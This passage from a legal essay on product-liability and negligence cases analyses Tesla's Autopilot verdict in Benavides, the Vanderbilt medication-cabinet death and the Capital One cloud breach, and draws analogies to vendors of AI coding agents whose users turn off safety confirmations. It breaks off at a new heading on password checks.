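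A partial override can mislead people in a way that a complete shutdown does not. The car was still steering, so McGee had some reason to think it was still monitoring for obstacles. Similarly, someone who turns off a coding agent's confirmations for file edits might assume that it will still ask before deleting a folder.

### Twenty-three strikeouts

Tesla's system reminded drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. If a driver ignored enough reminders, it locked them out of Autosteer for the rest of the drive. The parties called this lockout a "strikeout". McGee had 23 strikeouts in three months, many less than ten minutes apart. He had found that he could pull over, shift into Park and back into Drive, and continue with Autopilot on. By the time of the crash, he had had one strikeout and five audible warnings on that trip and was one chime away from another strikeout.

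McGee's conduct differed from the circumvention that protected the manufacturer in *Robinson* because he broke nothing and the lockout ended whenever he restarted the drive. Tesla also had a record of what he was doing but, according to Judge Bloom's account of the facts, did not give him extra training or significantly restrict his use of the feature.

The plaintiffs' other expert, Alan Moore, proposed suspending Autosteer for a week after three forced disengagements. Cummings thought that a remedy Tesla introduced in a later recall would "probably" have suspended McGee's access on the day of the crash. Tesla cited its "three strikes" lockout rule, introduced in August 2016, as evidence that it was trying to keep drivers attentive. The rule supports that claim, but McGee's record shows that it did little to restrain a driver who kept ignoring it.

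Evidence like this shows that the vendor knew about one user's habits and could have restricted that user, not just that a safeguard works badly in general. An AI company might have logs of a customer who repeatedly runs an agent in bypass mode on live systems and has already lost data twice. The company could suspend the mode for that account, and if it didn't, a third accident would be hard to call unforeseeable.

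### Three missing features

The plaintiffs' first design complaint was that Autopilot worked on Card Sound Road at all. Tesla's manual restricted Autosteer to highways and limited-access roads, but drivers could turn it on elsewhere. Cadillac's Super Cruise already had geofencing, which uses the car's location to block a system outside approved areas. In 2017 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, had recommended that carmakers limit such systems to the conditions they designed them for.

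In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) replied that more than 70 models offered driver assistance in 2019 and only the Cadillac CT6 had geofencing. The Cadillac system was hands-free and relied on maps. Tesla's system used cameras to follow lane markings, and its drivers were supposed to hold the wheel. Tesla also cited industry guidance that left drivers to decide when and where to use a Level 2 system.

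This shows that geofencing was unusual, but not that it was impractical. Tesla had already defined the boundary in its manual, and its cars evidently had some way to distinguish highways from other roads, because they already applied the 45 mph limit only off the highway.

The second missing feature was a camera to monitor the driver. Tesla checked attention by detecting hands on the wheel, and by its own account, the car detected McGee's hands continuously for the last 20 seconds, while he was looking for his phone. Tesla argued that his hands told the system he was in control, and that only four cars at the time monitored drivers with cameras. But the hand detection also helps the plaintiffs, because a hand on the wheel is poor evidence that someone is watching the road. Clicking an approval prompt is similarly poor evidence that someone has read the command.

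The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, later concluded that Autopilot's controls did not do enough to ensure that drivers paid attention. Tesla objected that NHTSA reached this conclusion five years after the crash. A Florida rule supports this objection because it requires jurors to judge a design by the state of the art when the company made the product, not when the injury happened.

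The third complaint was that the car detected the Tahoe but did not brake. Tesla said the detection came from "shadow mode", software that collects data for future features but cannot brake or steer. Emergency braking systems in 2019 were meant to prevent collisions with the back of a vehicle in the same lane. Tesla argued that if they also reacted to objects outside the lane, cars would sometimes brake for no reason and the car behind might hit them.

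Tesla's expert, Ryan Harrington, tested a Mercedes, a Subaru and a Volvo from 2019. Judge Bloom excluded his daytime tests at 25 mph because they were too unlike the crash, but she allowed the night-time tests. Tesla said the tests proved that no car on the market could have avoided a collision at McGee's speed. The plaintiffs objected that Harrington had left the test cars' driver-assistance systems off. Tesla's argument is still more persuasive here than on geofencing, because the plaintiffs had no example of a 2019 car that would have stopped, and McGee was pressing the accelerator. As a fallback, Moore argued that an audible warning, once the car had detected the obstacles, would have given McGee time to avoid the crash or at least slow down.

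### The driver accepted responsibility

The plaintiffs also claimed that Tesla failed to warn drivers adequately. Tesla replied that every driver knows it is dangerous not to watch the road. Judge Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida asked instead whether it was obvious that a driver could not rely on Autopilot to avoid a collision, and held that reasonable people could disagree about that.

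McGee testified that he knew the car was not self-driving, that it would not stop at stop signs, and that he was responsible for controlling it. But he also testified that he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes and stop for a parked car. Judge Bloom saw no contradiction, since a ship's captain is responsible for the voyage but may still trust the first mate to step in.

This distinction matters for AI companies' dialogs. Before first using Autosteer, McGee had to enable it on the touchscreen and accept its limitations, much as a Claude Code user must accept responsibility before using bypass mode. The judge did not dismiss the warning claim despite his acceptance. A person can sincerely accept responsibility for a tool and still misunderstand what it will do, so a dialog that only establishes who is responsible may be weak evidence that the user understood the danger.

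Florida courts generally reject a warning claim if the user never read the warning, since better wording would have made no difference. Tesla relied on this rule because McGee had not read the manual. The plaintiffs answered that the manual was available only on the touchscreen and was hard to find. Florida makes an exception when the manufacturer's fault keeps someone from reading a warning. The plaintiffs also criticised the warnings the car gave while it was being driven, and Tesla's argument about the manual does not apply to those.

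Benavides Leon and Angulo were bystanders and had no chance to read Tesla's warnings. Judge Bloom noted that Florida courts regularly allow bystanders to sue over a manufacturer's failure to warn the user, so a vendor can be liable to a bystander for inadequately warning its user.

### Marketing that the driver never saw

Tesla had said in a video that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". Its chief executive, Elon Musk, said in 2016 that cars on Autopilot were already safer than human drivers. Two days before the crash, he suggested that a sufficiently reliable system would hardly need driver monitoring. In a survey Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers (about 7%) thought a car with Autopilot could drive itself.

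There was no evidence that McGee had seen the video or heard Musk's claims, and he said that Musk had not influenced his purchase. Fortune (2025) reported that Judge Bloom dismissed a separate negligent misrepresentation claim before trial. But she held that the statements were still relevant to whether the danger was obvious, because that test concerns what a reasonable person would have understood, not what McGee personally had heard.

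Tesla argued after the trial that the plaintiffs had used Musk's predictions about future cars to attack a 2019 model. It also pointed out that Musk had cautioned that Autopilot did not account for traffic lights or stop signs. Judge Bloom had ruled before trial that jurors could hear Musk's general remarks about Autopilot but not clearly forward-looking ones, and Tesla said the plaintiffs' lawyers repeatedly violated that ruling.

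A California judge allowed marketing a larger role in a case about a 2023 crash, in which a Model S on Autopilot hit a parked fire engine, killing the driver and seriously injuring his brother. IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026) reported that Judge Vince Chhabria found the name "Autopilot" itself misleading and let a fraudulent misrepresentation claim proceed. Tesla settled on confidential terms in September 2026, before a jury could hear the case.

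These rulings suggest that a vendor's advertising can undercut its warnings. If an AI company promotes an agent as safe to leave running overnight, it will have trouble arguing that everyone knew the agent needed supervision, even if the user in the case never saw the advertisement.

### Whether McGee was the only cause

Tesla's simplest argument was that McGee alone caused the crash. He drove that road regularly and agreed that the car had stopped at the sign on earlier trips only because he braked. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that he might have reached for his phone in any car, and that drivers run the same stop sign without Autopilot. Disabling Autopilot would not have stopped him from pressing the accelerator.

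Judge Bloom replied that an injury can have more than one legal cause. The plaintiffs needed evidence that a defect was, more likely than not, a substantial factor in the crash, but they did not have to rule out the possibility that McGee would have crashed anyway. They argued that Autopilot made drivers complacent, that Tesla could have foreseen this, and that a better design would have kept McGee more attentive.

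Cummings had no study showing that Tesla drivers reach for dropped objects more often than other drivers, which is the argument's weak point. The strikeouts partly fill this gap because they record McGee's inattention with Autopilot on, but no comparable record showed how he drove without it. A user who sues over a missing confirmation faces a similar difficulty because of approval fatigue.

### How $129 million became $243 million

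In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. It valued the losses at $129 million, with $59 million for Benavides Leon's death and $70 million for Angulo's injuries. Tesla's share was 33% of that, or $42.57 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant rather than compensate the victims, bringing Tesla's total to $242.57 million.

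McGee's 67% came to $86.43 million. He had already settled with the plaintiffs, and Tesla did not have to pay his share under the judgment. In a state with pure joint and several liability, the plaintiffs could have pursued Tesla for the whole $129 million, subject to any credit for McGee's settlement. According to Electrek (2026), Tesla rejected a $60 million settlement offer before the trial.

The jury could consider punitive damages because Judge Bloom had ruled that the evidence might show a "reckless disregard of human life" for the sake of product development and profit. Tesla bore a third of the blame, and its share of the compensatory damages is about one-sixth of the judgment. The punitive award makes up the rest.

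It is unclear which defect persuaded the jurors, as Tesla pointed out when it asked for a new trial. The 33% therefore cannot be attributed to the missing geofence, the strikeouts or the marketing alone. On 20 February 2026, Judge Bloom upheld the whole verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments.

### Cases where the person in charge overrode more

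Tesla had won an earlier trial, *Molander v. Tesla*, in California in 2023. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes it as the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot. It contrasts the case with *Benavides*, stressing that the *Molander* driver had been drinking and that the people hurt in Key Largo were bystanders. The second difference is less clear-cut, because passengers were also hurt in the California crash.

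The two cases also rested on different theories. The *Molander* plaintiffs said the car had suddenly veered off a highway by itself. Tesla disputed that Autopilot was on, and the jury found no manufacturing defect. The jury did not decide whether Autopilot's design encourages drivers to stop paying attention, which was the central issue in *Benavides*.

In a 2026 crash in Texas, the driver overrode Autopilot more completely than McGee had. The car, a Tesla Model 3, drove into a family's home and killed a 76-year-old woman. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reported the NTSB's finding that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which "overrode" Autopilot. McGee had pressed his accelerator no more than 20% of the way, and his car was still steering itself.

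The finding would help Tesla argue that the driver was the sole cause, since it is harder to claim that someone was relying on Autopilot while giving the car full power. A lawyer for the family could still ask whether the driver pressed the wrong pedal, and whether the car should have limited its acceleration towards a house. Those complaints would concern the car's response to its accelerator, not drivers trusting Autopilot too much.

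In March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had set Volvo's automatic emergency braking to switch off whenever its own system was in control, to keep the two from interfering with each other. The NTSB found that the test driver had been looking at a phone, and it also criticised Uber's safety procedures. Uber soon settled with members of Herzberg's family. Prosecutors did not charge the company, but the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Uber resembles the knowledgeable buyer in *Scarangella*, since it knew about Volvo's safeguard, understood the technology and controlled how its employees used the car. That makes Uber a more natural defendant than Volvo, and it suggests that a business which replaces an agent's confirmations with its own checks will be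 held responsible for those checks.

### Tesla's case on appeal

Tesla has appealed (No. 26-10858) to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. Several groups filed briefs supporting Tesla on 9 July 2026. In the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), the Chamber and three trade associations argued that ordinary consumers in 2019 did not expect geofencing, driver cameras or braking for hazards outside the lane. They also warned of an "innovation tax", saying that a company may leave out a safety feature if adding it would make the company liable for not adding several more.

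Judge Newman had a similar worry about guards on meat grinders in *Liriano*. The argument is strongest against the braking claim, which would have required Tesla to do something no carmaker had yet done. It is weaker against geofencing or a longer lockout, because these would have limited an existing feature to the conditions in Tesla's own manual. The plaintiffs had answered a version of this argument before trial, saying that they were not demanding a perfect car but that Tesla could easily have made "a far less deadly one".

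Tesla also wants a new trial because of evidence it considers prejudicial. The plaintiffs' lawyers told jurors that Tesla's handling of the crash data showed "consciousness of guilt". Tesla says Judge Bloom had found no bad faith, but Electrek reported that the judge sanctioned the company in October 2025 for conduct in the case that she called "willful" and "deliberate".

The punitive award looks more vulnerable than the finding of liability. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that campaigns for limited government, argued that punitive damages are unavailable when a manufacturer followed industry standards, took steps to reduce the risk, or was less to blame than someone else. It relied on *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), in which a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages in another Autopilot case. Tesla had told Judge Bloom that the record in *Banner* was practically the same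 and that a federal court applying Florida law had to follow that decision.

The plaintiffs' reply depends on how much Tesla knew. Industry practice is a weaker excuse for a company that had received the NTSB's recommendation and recorded drivers ignoring its reminders. Their lawyer, Adam Boumel, said after the February ruling that Tesla had put Autopilot on the road "before it was ready and before it was safe".

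Even if punitive damages are available, a court may reduce the $200 million award. Florida generally caps punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages "awarded" to each claimant. Tesla reads this as three times its own share of those damages, or 3 × $42.57 million = $127.71 million. If the cap is instead based on the full $129 million in compensatory damages, it is $387 million, well above the award. Tesla's reading has some logic, because under the alternative a company with 1% of the blame for a $300,000 loss would owe $3,000 in compensation but could face $900,000 in punitive damages.

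Tesla and the Washington Legal Foundation also argue that the US Constitution allows punitive damages no larger than the compensatory award here. These arguments would produce very different bills:

| If the appeals court decides that | Compensatory | Punitive | Tesla owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judgment stands | $42.57 million | $200 million | $242.57 million |
| Florida's cap applies to Tesla's share | $42.57 million | $127.71 million | $170.28 million |
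| The Constitution requires a one-to-one ratio | $42.57 million | $42.57 million | $85.14 million |
| Punitive damages are unavailable | $42.57 million | $0 | $42.57 million |
| Tesla is not liable | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Tesla had also asked Judge Bloom to reduce the jury's $129 million valuation to $69 million, which would have cut Tesla's share to about $22.8 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) still listed the appeal as pending in August 2026.

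Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the court to throw out the judgment against Tesla or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory award, according to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026).

Florida Senate Bill 1616, introduced by Senator Tom Leek, would have limited the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems and allowed punitive damages only in specified circumstances. It died in the Judiciary Committee on 13 March 2026, three weeks after Judge Bloom upheld the verdict, but legislators can reintroduce it in the next session.

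## Overriding a hospital medicine cabinet: the Vanderbilt death of 2017

Hospital staff also override safeguards, sometimes many times a day. At Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, nurses took drugs from automated dispensing cabinets, which normally release a drug only after a pharmacist has checked the doctor's order. An override let a nurse skip that check in an emergency. In December 2017, nurse RaDonda Vaught used an override when there was no emergency and took out the wrong drug, and her patient died. A jury later convicted Vaught of negligent homicide. The hospital settled with the patient's family, and the cabinet's maker does not appear to have faced any claim.

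### The wrong drug

Charlene Murphey, 75, was recovering from a brain bleed when she went for a full-body scan on 26 December. She was claustrophobic, so a doctor ordered Versed, a sedative. The order went into the computer at 2:47 pm, and a pharmacist approved it two minutes later. Vaught went to get the drug while training a new colleague and helping wherever her unit needed her.

KFF Health News' *As a Nurse Faces Prison for a Deadly Error, Her Colleagues Worry* describes what happened next, based on court filings. Vaught typed "VE" into the cabinet but did not find Versed, because she needed to search for its generic name, midazolam. She then triggered the override, which gave her access to many more drugs, and typed "VE" again. This time the cabinet offered vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing. She took it out at 2:59.

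Vecuronium comes as a powder, so Vaught read the mixing instructions on the back of the vial, but she did not check the name. She injected the drug and left. She later said another nurse had told her Murphey did not need monitoring. At 3:29 staff called for emergency help because Murphey was unresponsive and had no pulse. They restarted her heart, but she had severe brain damage and died early the next morning.

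Vaught missed or dismissed several signs of the mistake:

- a pop-up notice that the drug was not in Murphey's profile, the list of drugs ordered for her
- a red box on the screen reserving overrides for urgent orders
- the powder itself, since Versed is a liquid
- the name on the vial
- the words "Warning: Paralyzing Agent" on the vial's cap

Prosecutors counted at least five warnings or pop-ups about a paralysing drug, but the two on-screen notices that hospital staff described to federal inspectors were less specific. One stated that the drug Vaught had chosen was not in Murphey's profile, which matched what she already believed, because she had just failed to find Versed there. The other, a red box, was about when to use an override and did not indicate that she had picked the wrong drug. The vial's cap is much stronger evidence against her, because it named the danger and, as prosecutors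 pointed out, she had to look directly at it to put the needle in.

She also skipped the checks that did not depend on the cabinet. The University of Florida's *Vanderbilt Case* (2022) notes that she did not confirm the drug either when she removed it or at the bedside. A barcode scanner might have caught that the drug did not match the doctor's order, but Vanderbilt had not yet installed scanners in radiology.

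### How common overrides were

Vaught told the Tennessee Board of Nursing that "overriding was something we did as part of our practice every day." She said an upgrade to the hospital's records system was causing delays at the cabinets, and that Vanderbilt had told nurses to use overrides to work around the delays. By her count, Murphey's care alone had required at least 20 overrides in three days.

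Some of the evidence supports her. KFF Health News' *In Nurse's Trial, Investigator Says Hospital Bears 'Heavy' Responsibility for Patient Death* reported that Ethan Gulley, a former Vanderbilt nurse called by the prosecution, also described delays at the cabinets and said nurses could use overrides to overcome them. A state health investigator had also heard about computer problems at Vanderbilt. The hospital has neither confirmed nor denied that overrides were widespread.

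Two outside experts told KFF Health News that nurses elsewhere commonly use overrides, but that it should not have been so easy to get vecuronium this way. One of them, Lorie Brown, a past president of the American Association of Nurse Attorneys, thought nobody should ever be able to get it by override. After the death, Vanderbilt took vecuronium off its override list but left rocuronium, a similar paralysing drug, on it because doctors may need rocuronium immediately to put in a breathing tube. Federal inspectors criticised the hospital for not adding further precautions.

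Two decisions led to the override. The hospital decided which drugs nurses could obtain without a pharmacist's check, and Vaught decided to use that access for a routine sedative. The hospital's decision is easy to overlook because it came before the day of the accident. A company that lets its staff run an AI agent makes a similar decision when it chooses which actions they can approve by themselves.

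Overrides were routine, so it is hard to call Vaught's override itself reckless, but that doesn't excuse her failure to read the vial. The override skipped a pharmacist's check, which made her own check more important. Terry Bosen, the pharmacist who ran Vanderbilt's medication safety programme, testified that the hospital expected a nurse using an override to check the drug against the order.

### What happened to the nurse and the hospital

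Vanderbilt fired Vaught within about a week. The state health department looked into a complaint against her and closed it in October 2018 without taking action, but reopened the matter that December after a new complaint. In July 2021 the nursing board revoked her licence and fined her $3,000.

In March 2022 a jury acquitted her of reckless homicide but convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult. KFF Health News reported that the neglect conviction alone carried three to six years in prison. Judge Jennifer Smith instead gave her three years' probation and agreed to erase the conviction if she completed the probation, according to the outlet's article *No Prison Time for Tennessee Nurse Convicted of Fatal Drug Error*.

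Vaught also tried to get her licence back. After the verdict, Bosen had written to the judge that limits programmed into the override could lead a nurse to choose the wrong drug through confirmation bias, "expecting to see something that isn't there". Vaught wanted the nursing board to consider this letter, but the Tennessee Court of Appeals refused her request in *RaDonda Vaught v. Tennessee Board of Nursing* (2025). The court noted that her lawyer could have asked Bosen about this at the original hearing, and that the letter would not have outweighed Vaught's admission that she never checked the vial.

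The hospital faced milder consequences. It did not report the error to state or federal regulators as the law required, and the local medical examiner's office, which had heard nothing definite about vecuronium, recorded a natural death. Regulators learned of the error from an anonymous tip. HealthLeaders (2018) reported a federal notice that Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, would stop paying for patients admitted to Vanderbilt after 9 December 2018. This severe penalty never took effect. Nashville Medical News' *Vanderbilt Comments on Patient Error, CMS Corrective Action Plan* (2018) reports that the federal agency that runs Medicare accepted the hospital's correction plan on 29 November.

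At Vaught's trial, a state investigator testified that the health department believed Vanderbilt carried "a heavy burden of responsibility". The department did not discipline the hospital, because its lawyer had advised that discipline required gross negligence.

Vanderbilt paid the family under a settlement that bars them from discussing the death publicly. Employers are generally liable for harm their employees cause through negligence at work, so a hospital in this position has a strong reason to settle even if it blames the nurse. Under the same rule, a company would usually have to pay an outsider whose data an employee destroyed by running an AI agent carelessly, though the employee may still lose their job.

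### Criminal blame for the last person to act

Civil juries can divide the blame, as they did in *Hoover* and *Benavides*, but a criminal jury decides only whether the defendant committed the crime, so it cannot assign the hospital a share. The investigation behind the charge may be just as narrow. The state's lead investigator testified that she had looked only at Vaught's error and not at what Vanderbilt or its other employees did.

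*Criminalization of Human Error and a Guilty Verdict*, from the patient safety nonprofit ECRI, argued that the defence never fully explained the hospital's failures to the jury. These included a cabinet that gave access to the paralysing drug vecuronium after a user typed two letters, a search function that could not look for brand and generic names at the same time, and an ordering system that still used the name Versed, a brand discontinued in 2003. The hospital also stored vecuronium loose, although it could have kept it in a sealed emergency kit.

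These failures explain how Vaught ended up with the wrong vial, but they do less to explain why she injected its contents without reading the label. Working Nurse's *Nursing & Healthcare News* reported that the jurors, one of them a nurse, found her care "so far below the proper standard" that they convicted her. The verdict can be right about Vaught even if it leaves most of the causes of the death unexamined.

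Prosecutors likewise charged only the test driver after the Uber crash in Arizona. The last person to act is easy to identify, but the decisions that made the mistake possible may have come from several committees over several years. An employee who approves an agent's disastrous command could be in the same position, especially if the company keeps good logs of approvals but poor records of who chose the settings.

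Kentucky responded to the Vaught case with a 2024 law that gives health workers immunity from criminal liability for mistakes on the job. The law does not stop an injured patient from suing.

### What a dismissed alert proves

A vendor will often want to argue that a user who dismissed a warning knew the risk and accepted it. The split verdict in Vaught's case tests this argument. In Tennessee, recklessness means being aware of a serious risk and consciously disregarding it, while criminal negligence means failing to notice a serious risk that one should have noticed. The jurors had evidence that Vaught dismissed several warnings, and they still chose negligence over recklessness. They apparently thought she had been extremely careless but had not knowingly risked Murphey's life.

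Research on prescribing alerts gives more reason for caution. When a doctor orders a drug that may be unsafe for a patient, hospital software often interrupts with an alert, which the doctor can accept or override. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) examined all 101,492 drug allergy alerts that prescribers received at a large Alabama hospital in 2023. Prescribers overrode 98.9% of them, and 98.5% even when the patient's recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening.

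Many of those alerts were probably false alarms. In 70% of cases the patient had received the same drug before, and only 9.7% of alerts involved the exact drug listed as the patient's allergy. Physicians at the hospital told the researchers that they often expect these alerts and select a meaningless reason to get past them.

Two earlier American studies had reviewers judge individual overrides, which Masud and colleagues did not do. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (2013) covered 24,849 drug interaction alerts at primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. Clinicians accepted 40% of the alerts, perhaps because the practices had already filtered out many unimportant ones. Reviewers checked 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often and judged 68.2% of those overrides appropriate.

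The second study, *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* (2014), found much worse decisions. It looked at 4,120 alerts about drugs that may be unsuitable for patients with weak kidneys. Prescribers overrode 78.2% of the alerts. Reviewers examined a sample of 289 overrides and judged only 29.4% of them appropriate. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020), a review of 23 such studies, found that the share of appropriate overrides ranged from 29.4% to 100%.

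This research weakens the idea that dismissing a warning means accepting the risk, although none of it measured overrides at medicine cabinets. If people override nearly every alert, one more override is poor evidence that they understood a particular danger. Their earlier overrides may have been right, but the kidney study shows that habitual overrides can be wrong most of the time, so alert fatigue should not excuse every user. Comparative fault works better here than a rule that treats the click as consent, because jurors can reduce an award for carelessness without finding that the user made an informed choice.

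The vendor may also have to explain why it relied on a warning that almost everyone dismissed, much as the companies in *Hoover* had to answer for a shield that kept breaking.

Stronger alerts can work much better. In *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026), a specialty hospital sorted its alerts into three levels. Mandatory alerts stopped 96.91% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings 54.2%, and reminders 0.99%. The levels covered different kinds of error, so alert strength may not explain the whole difference, but the results suggest that a vendor would gain little by adding another reminder.

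In any case, Murphey never saw the cabinet's screen, and nothing Vaught clicked could accept a risk on her behalf.

### A safer search, switched off by default

Neither KFF Health News' *Nurse Convicted in Patient's Death Turns Fatal Drug Error Into a Cautionary Tale* (2026) nor the outlet's coverage of the trial reports any claim against the cabinet's maker. The family might have had an argument against the design, most obviously that it let a nurse reach a lethal drug by typing two letters.

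Omnicell and BD, the two companies that dominate the market, later changed their cabinets. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a nonprofit that collects reports of drug errors, had urged them to require the first five letters of a drug's name, because few cabinets hold two drugs that share those letters. Requiring three letters would probably have stopped Vaught, but Versed and verapamil start with the same three, and another nurse took verapamil by mistake two years later.

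KFF Health News' *At US Hospitals, a Drug Mix-Up Is Just a Few Keystrokes Away* (2022) found that Omnicell and BD had chosen different defaults. Omnicell added a five-letter search in 2020 but left it off by default, so its cabinets still accepted a single letter unless the hospital changed the setting. BD raised its default to three letters in 2019 and planned to raise it to five in 2022, while letting hospitals turn that off. A BD spokesperson said it was "ultimately up to the health care system to configure safety settings".

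Requiring a longer search term can delay access to a drug. Staff at one hospital chain tried to find morphine by typing M-O-R-F. A nurse near Atlanta spent almost 20 minutes looking for Solu-Medrol, an anti-inflammatory drug, because she had left out the hyphen. In an emergency, a delay like that could kill someone. The makers therefore have a legitimate reason to let hospitals adjust the setting, though a search that ignored hyphens and recognised common misspellings would remove much of the problem.

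Under New York's *Scarangella* rule, BD would be in a stronger position than Omnicell because its five-letter search is on by default and a hospital has to turn it off. A hospital may never have noticed Omnicell's version of the search in a software update.

Federal courts generally do not let plaintiffs use improvements made after an accident to prove that the earlier design was defective, so Murphey's family could not have used the 2020 update that way. A patient hurt in 2021 could, because the safer search already existed.

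### Warning the doctor instead of the patient

Makers of medical products have two further defences that most vendors lack. The first is the learned intermediary rule, which applies to failure-to-warn claims. Under it, the maker of a prescription drug or device usually has to warn only the prescribing doctor, not the patient. Courts reason that the doctor understands the technical information, knows the patient, and can decide whether the benefits justify the risk. If the warning to the doctor was inadequate, the patient can still sue.

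The rule would fit Murphey's case badly. Her doctor had ordered a different drug, so no prescriber considered whether vecuronium was right for her. Vaught was a trained professional, but she was carrying out an order and believed she had the drug it named. The rule makes most sense when an expert weighs the risk. It also has little effect on claims about a product's design.

A warning to the professional may not be enough even where the rule applies. In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017), a patient suffered serious complications after a surgeon used a robot to remove his prostate. The Washington Supreme Court held that the robot's maker also had a duty to warn the hospital that bought it, because the hospital could use the information to decide which surgeons could operate the robot and what training they needed.

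An AI vendor could argue, by analogy to the learned intermediary rule, that it only has to warn the engineer who operates an agent, not the engineer's clients. One reply, based on *Taylor*, is that the engineer's employer has the most control, because it decides who may turn off safety confirmations and on which systems, and a dialog that only the engineer sees doesn't warn the employer.

### When federal approval blocks a lawsuit

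The second defence is preemption, meaning that federal law displaces state law. A 1976 federal law bars states from imposing safety requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones on medical devices. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court decided that the law can block ordinary lawsuits as well as state regulations.

Charles Riegel was having a blocked artery widened when a balloon catheter burst inside him. The catheter's label advised against using it in arteries like his and set a maximum pressure of eight atmospheres, but his doctor had inflated it to ten. Medtronic, the catheter's maker, won the lawsuit because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had given the device premarket approval, which involves a detailed review of whether a high-risk device is safe and effective. Medtronic could instead have blamed the doctor for ignoring the label.

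The Court held by eight votes to one that a jury verdict against the approved design or label would amount to an additional state requirement. It worried that jurors see the person a device injured but not the patients it helped, whereas the FDA considers both. Justice Ginsburg dissented because she did not believe Congress had meant to take away most injured patients' right to compensation when it passed a law to make devices safer.

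*Riegel* has limits. Patients can still sue if the maker broke a federal requirement and state law imposes the same duty. The decision does not protect the hospital or the doctor, who may become the only realistic defendants. And most devices never go through premarket approval. The FDA clears many of them because they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court had allowed design claims over a device cleared that way, noting that the FDA spent an average of 20 hours on such a review, compared with 1,200 for premarket approval.

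A cabinet that stores and releases drugs is unlikely to have gone through premarket approval, so its maker probably could not have relied on *Riegel* if Murphey's family had sued. A company that sells a general-purpose coding agent probably could not rely on it either, because no federal agency has approved the setting that turns off the agent's confirmations as safe. A state jury is therefore free to decide that the design was defective.

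## Cloud security settings: Capital One in 2019 and Snowflake in 2024

Omnicell supplied hospitals with a safer drug search but left them to turn it on. Cloud companies, which rent out computing power and storage over the internet, have often left security settings to their customers too. Two very large data thefts involved such settings, and the people whose details were stolen had no say in them. In 2019 a thief got into Capital One's files through a firewall that the bank had configured incorrectly. In 2024 thieves used stolen passwords to enter the accounts of companies that kept their data with Snowflake, where an optional protection was off.

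### How a provider divides the work

Many cloud providers publish a shared responsibility model, which divides security duties between the provider and its customer. Under the *Shared Responsibility Model* of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, AWS is responsible for security "of" the cloud, meaning the buildings, the hardware and the software that runs its services, while the customer is responsible for security "in" the cloud, which includes its data and settings.

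The division of responsibility depends on the type of service. A customer that rents a virtual server (EC2) has to update the operating system, secure the applications it installs and configure a firewall that AWS supplies. If the customer uses Amazon's file storage (S3) or one of its databases (DynamoDB), AWS also runs the operating system.

| Task | EC2 (virtual servers) | S3 and DynamoDB (storage and databases) |
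|---|---|---|
| Protecting buildings and hardware | AWS | AWS |
| Updating the operating system | Customer | AWS |
| Choosing encryption options and who can access the data | Customer | Customer |

The customer always decides who can access the data, and both thefts exploited weaknesses in that kind of control.

AWS calls software patching a shared control, but each task has one owner. AWS patches its own infrastructure, and customers patch their own operating systems and applications. This arrangement resembles several liability, where each wrongdoer pays only its own share. Lawyers for the people affected by the Snowflake thefts allege instead that a provider with a shared responsibility model is jointly responsible with its customers for protecting the data.

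AWS published its statement to explain the division of security duties to customers, and a provider can write the same division into its contracts. Courts will often enforce such terms between the provider and its business customer. But a cardholder or concertgoer has not agreed to them, and a judge decides independently what care the provider owed that person. The published model may still be useful evidence of what each company expected the other to do.

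### A misconfigured firewall at Capital One

In March 2019 Paige Thompson, a former Amazon engineer, found a firewall that Capital One had misconfigured on its AWS servers. She got the firewall to forward her requests to an internal AWS service, which issued her temporary credentials. These had broad permissions, so she could list and copy the bank's stored files. She took data on about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada, most of whom had applied for credit cards. A jury convicted her of wire fraud and computer crimes in 2022.

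Under AWS's model, Capital One was responsible for both the firewall settings and the permissions, and it bore most of the visible consequences. In August 2020 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates national banks, fined it $80 million for not assessing the risks properly before moving important systems to the cloud and for fixing the problems too slowly. Capital One later agreed to pay $190 million to settle a class action, or about $1.90, before legal fees, for each American whose data Thompson took.

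The victims also sued Amazon. In 2020 a federal judge in Virginia declined to throw out the whole case against it. The class settlement later ended the claims against both companies without any court deciding whether Amazon had been careless.

Capital One made the mistake that led to its 2019 breach, but Amazon's design affected how much damage the mistake could do. In October 2019 Senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Amazon. They argued that Amazon knew attackers could trick servers into handing over credentials, and that Google and Microsoft already had defences against this. Amazon replied that an attacker with that much access could have used other methods. The next month it released a more protective version of the credential service, but customers could keep using the old one.

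### Passwords with no second check

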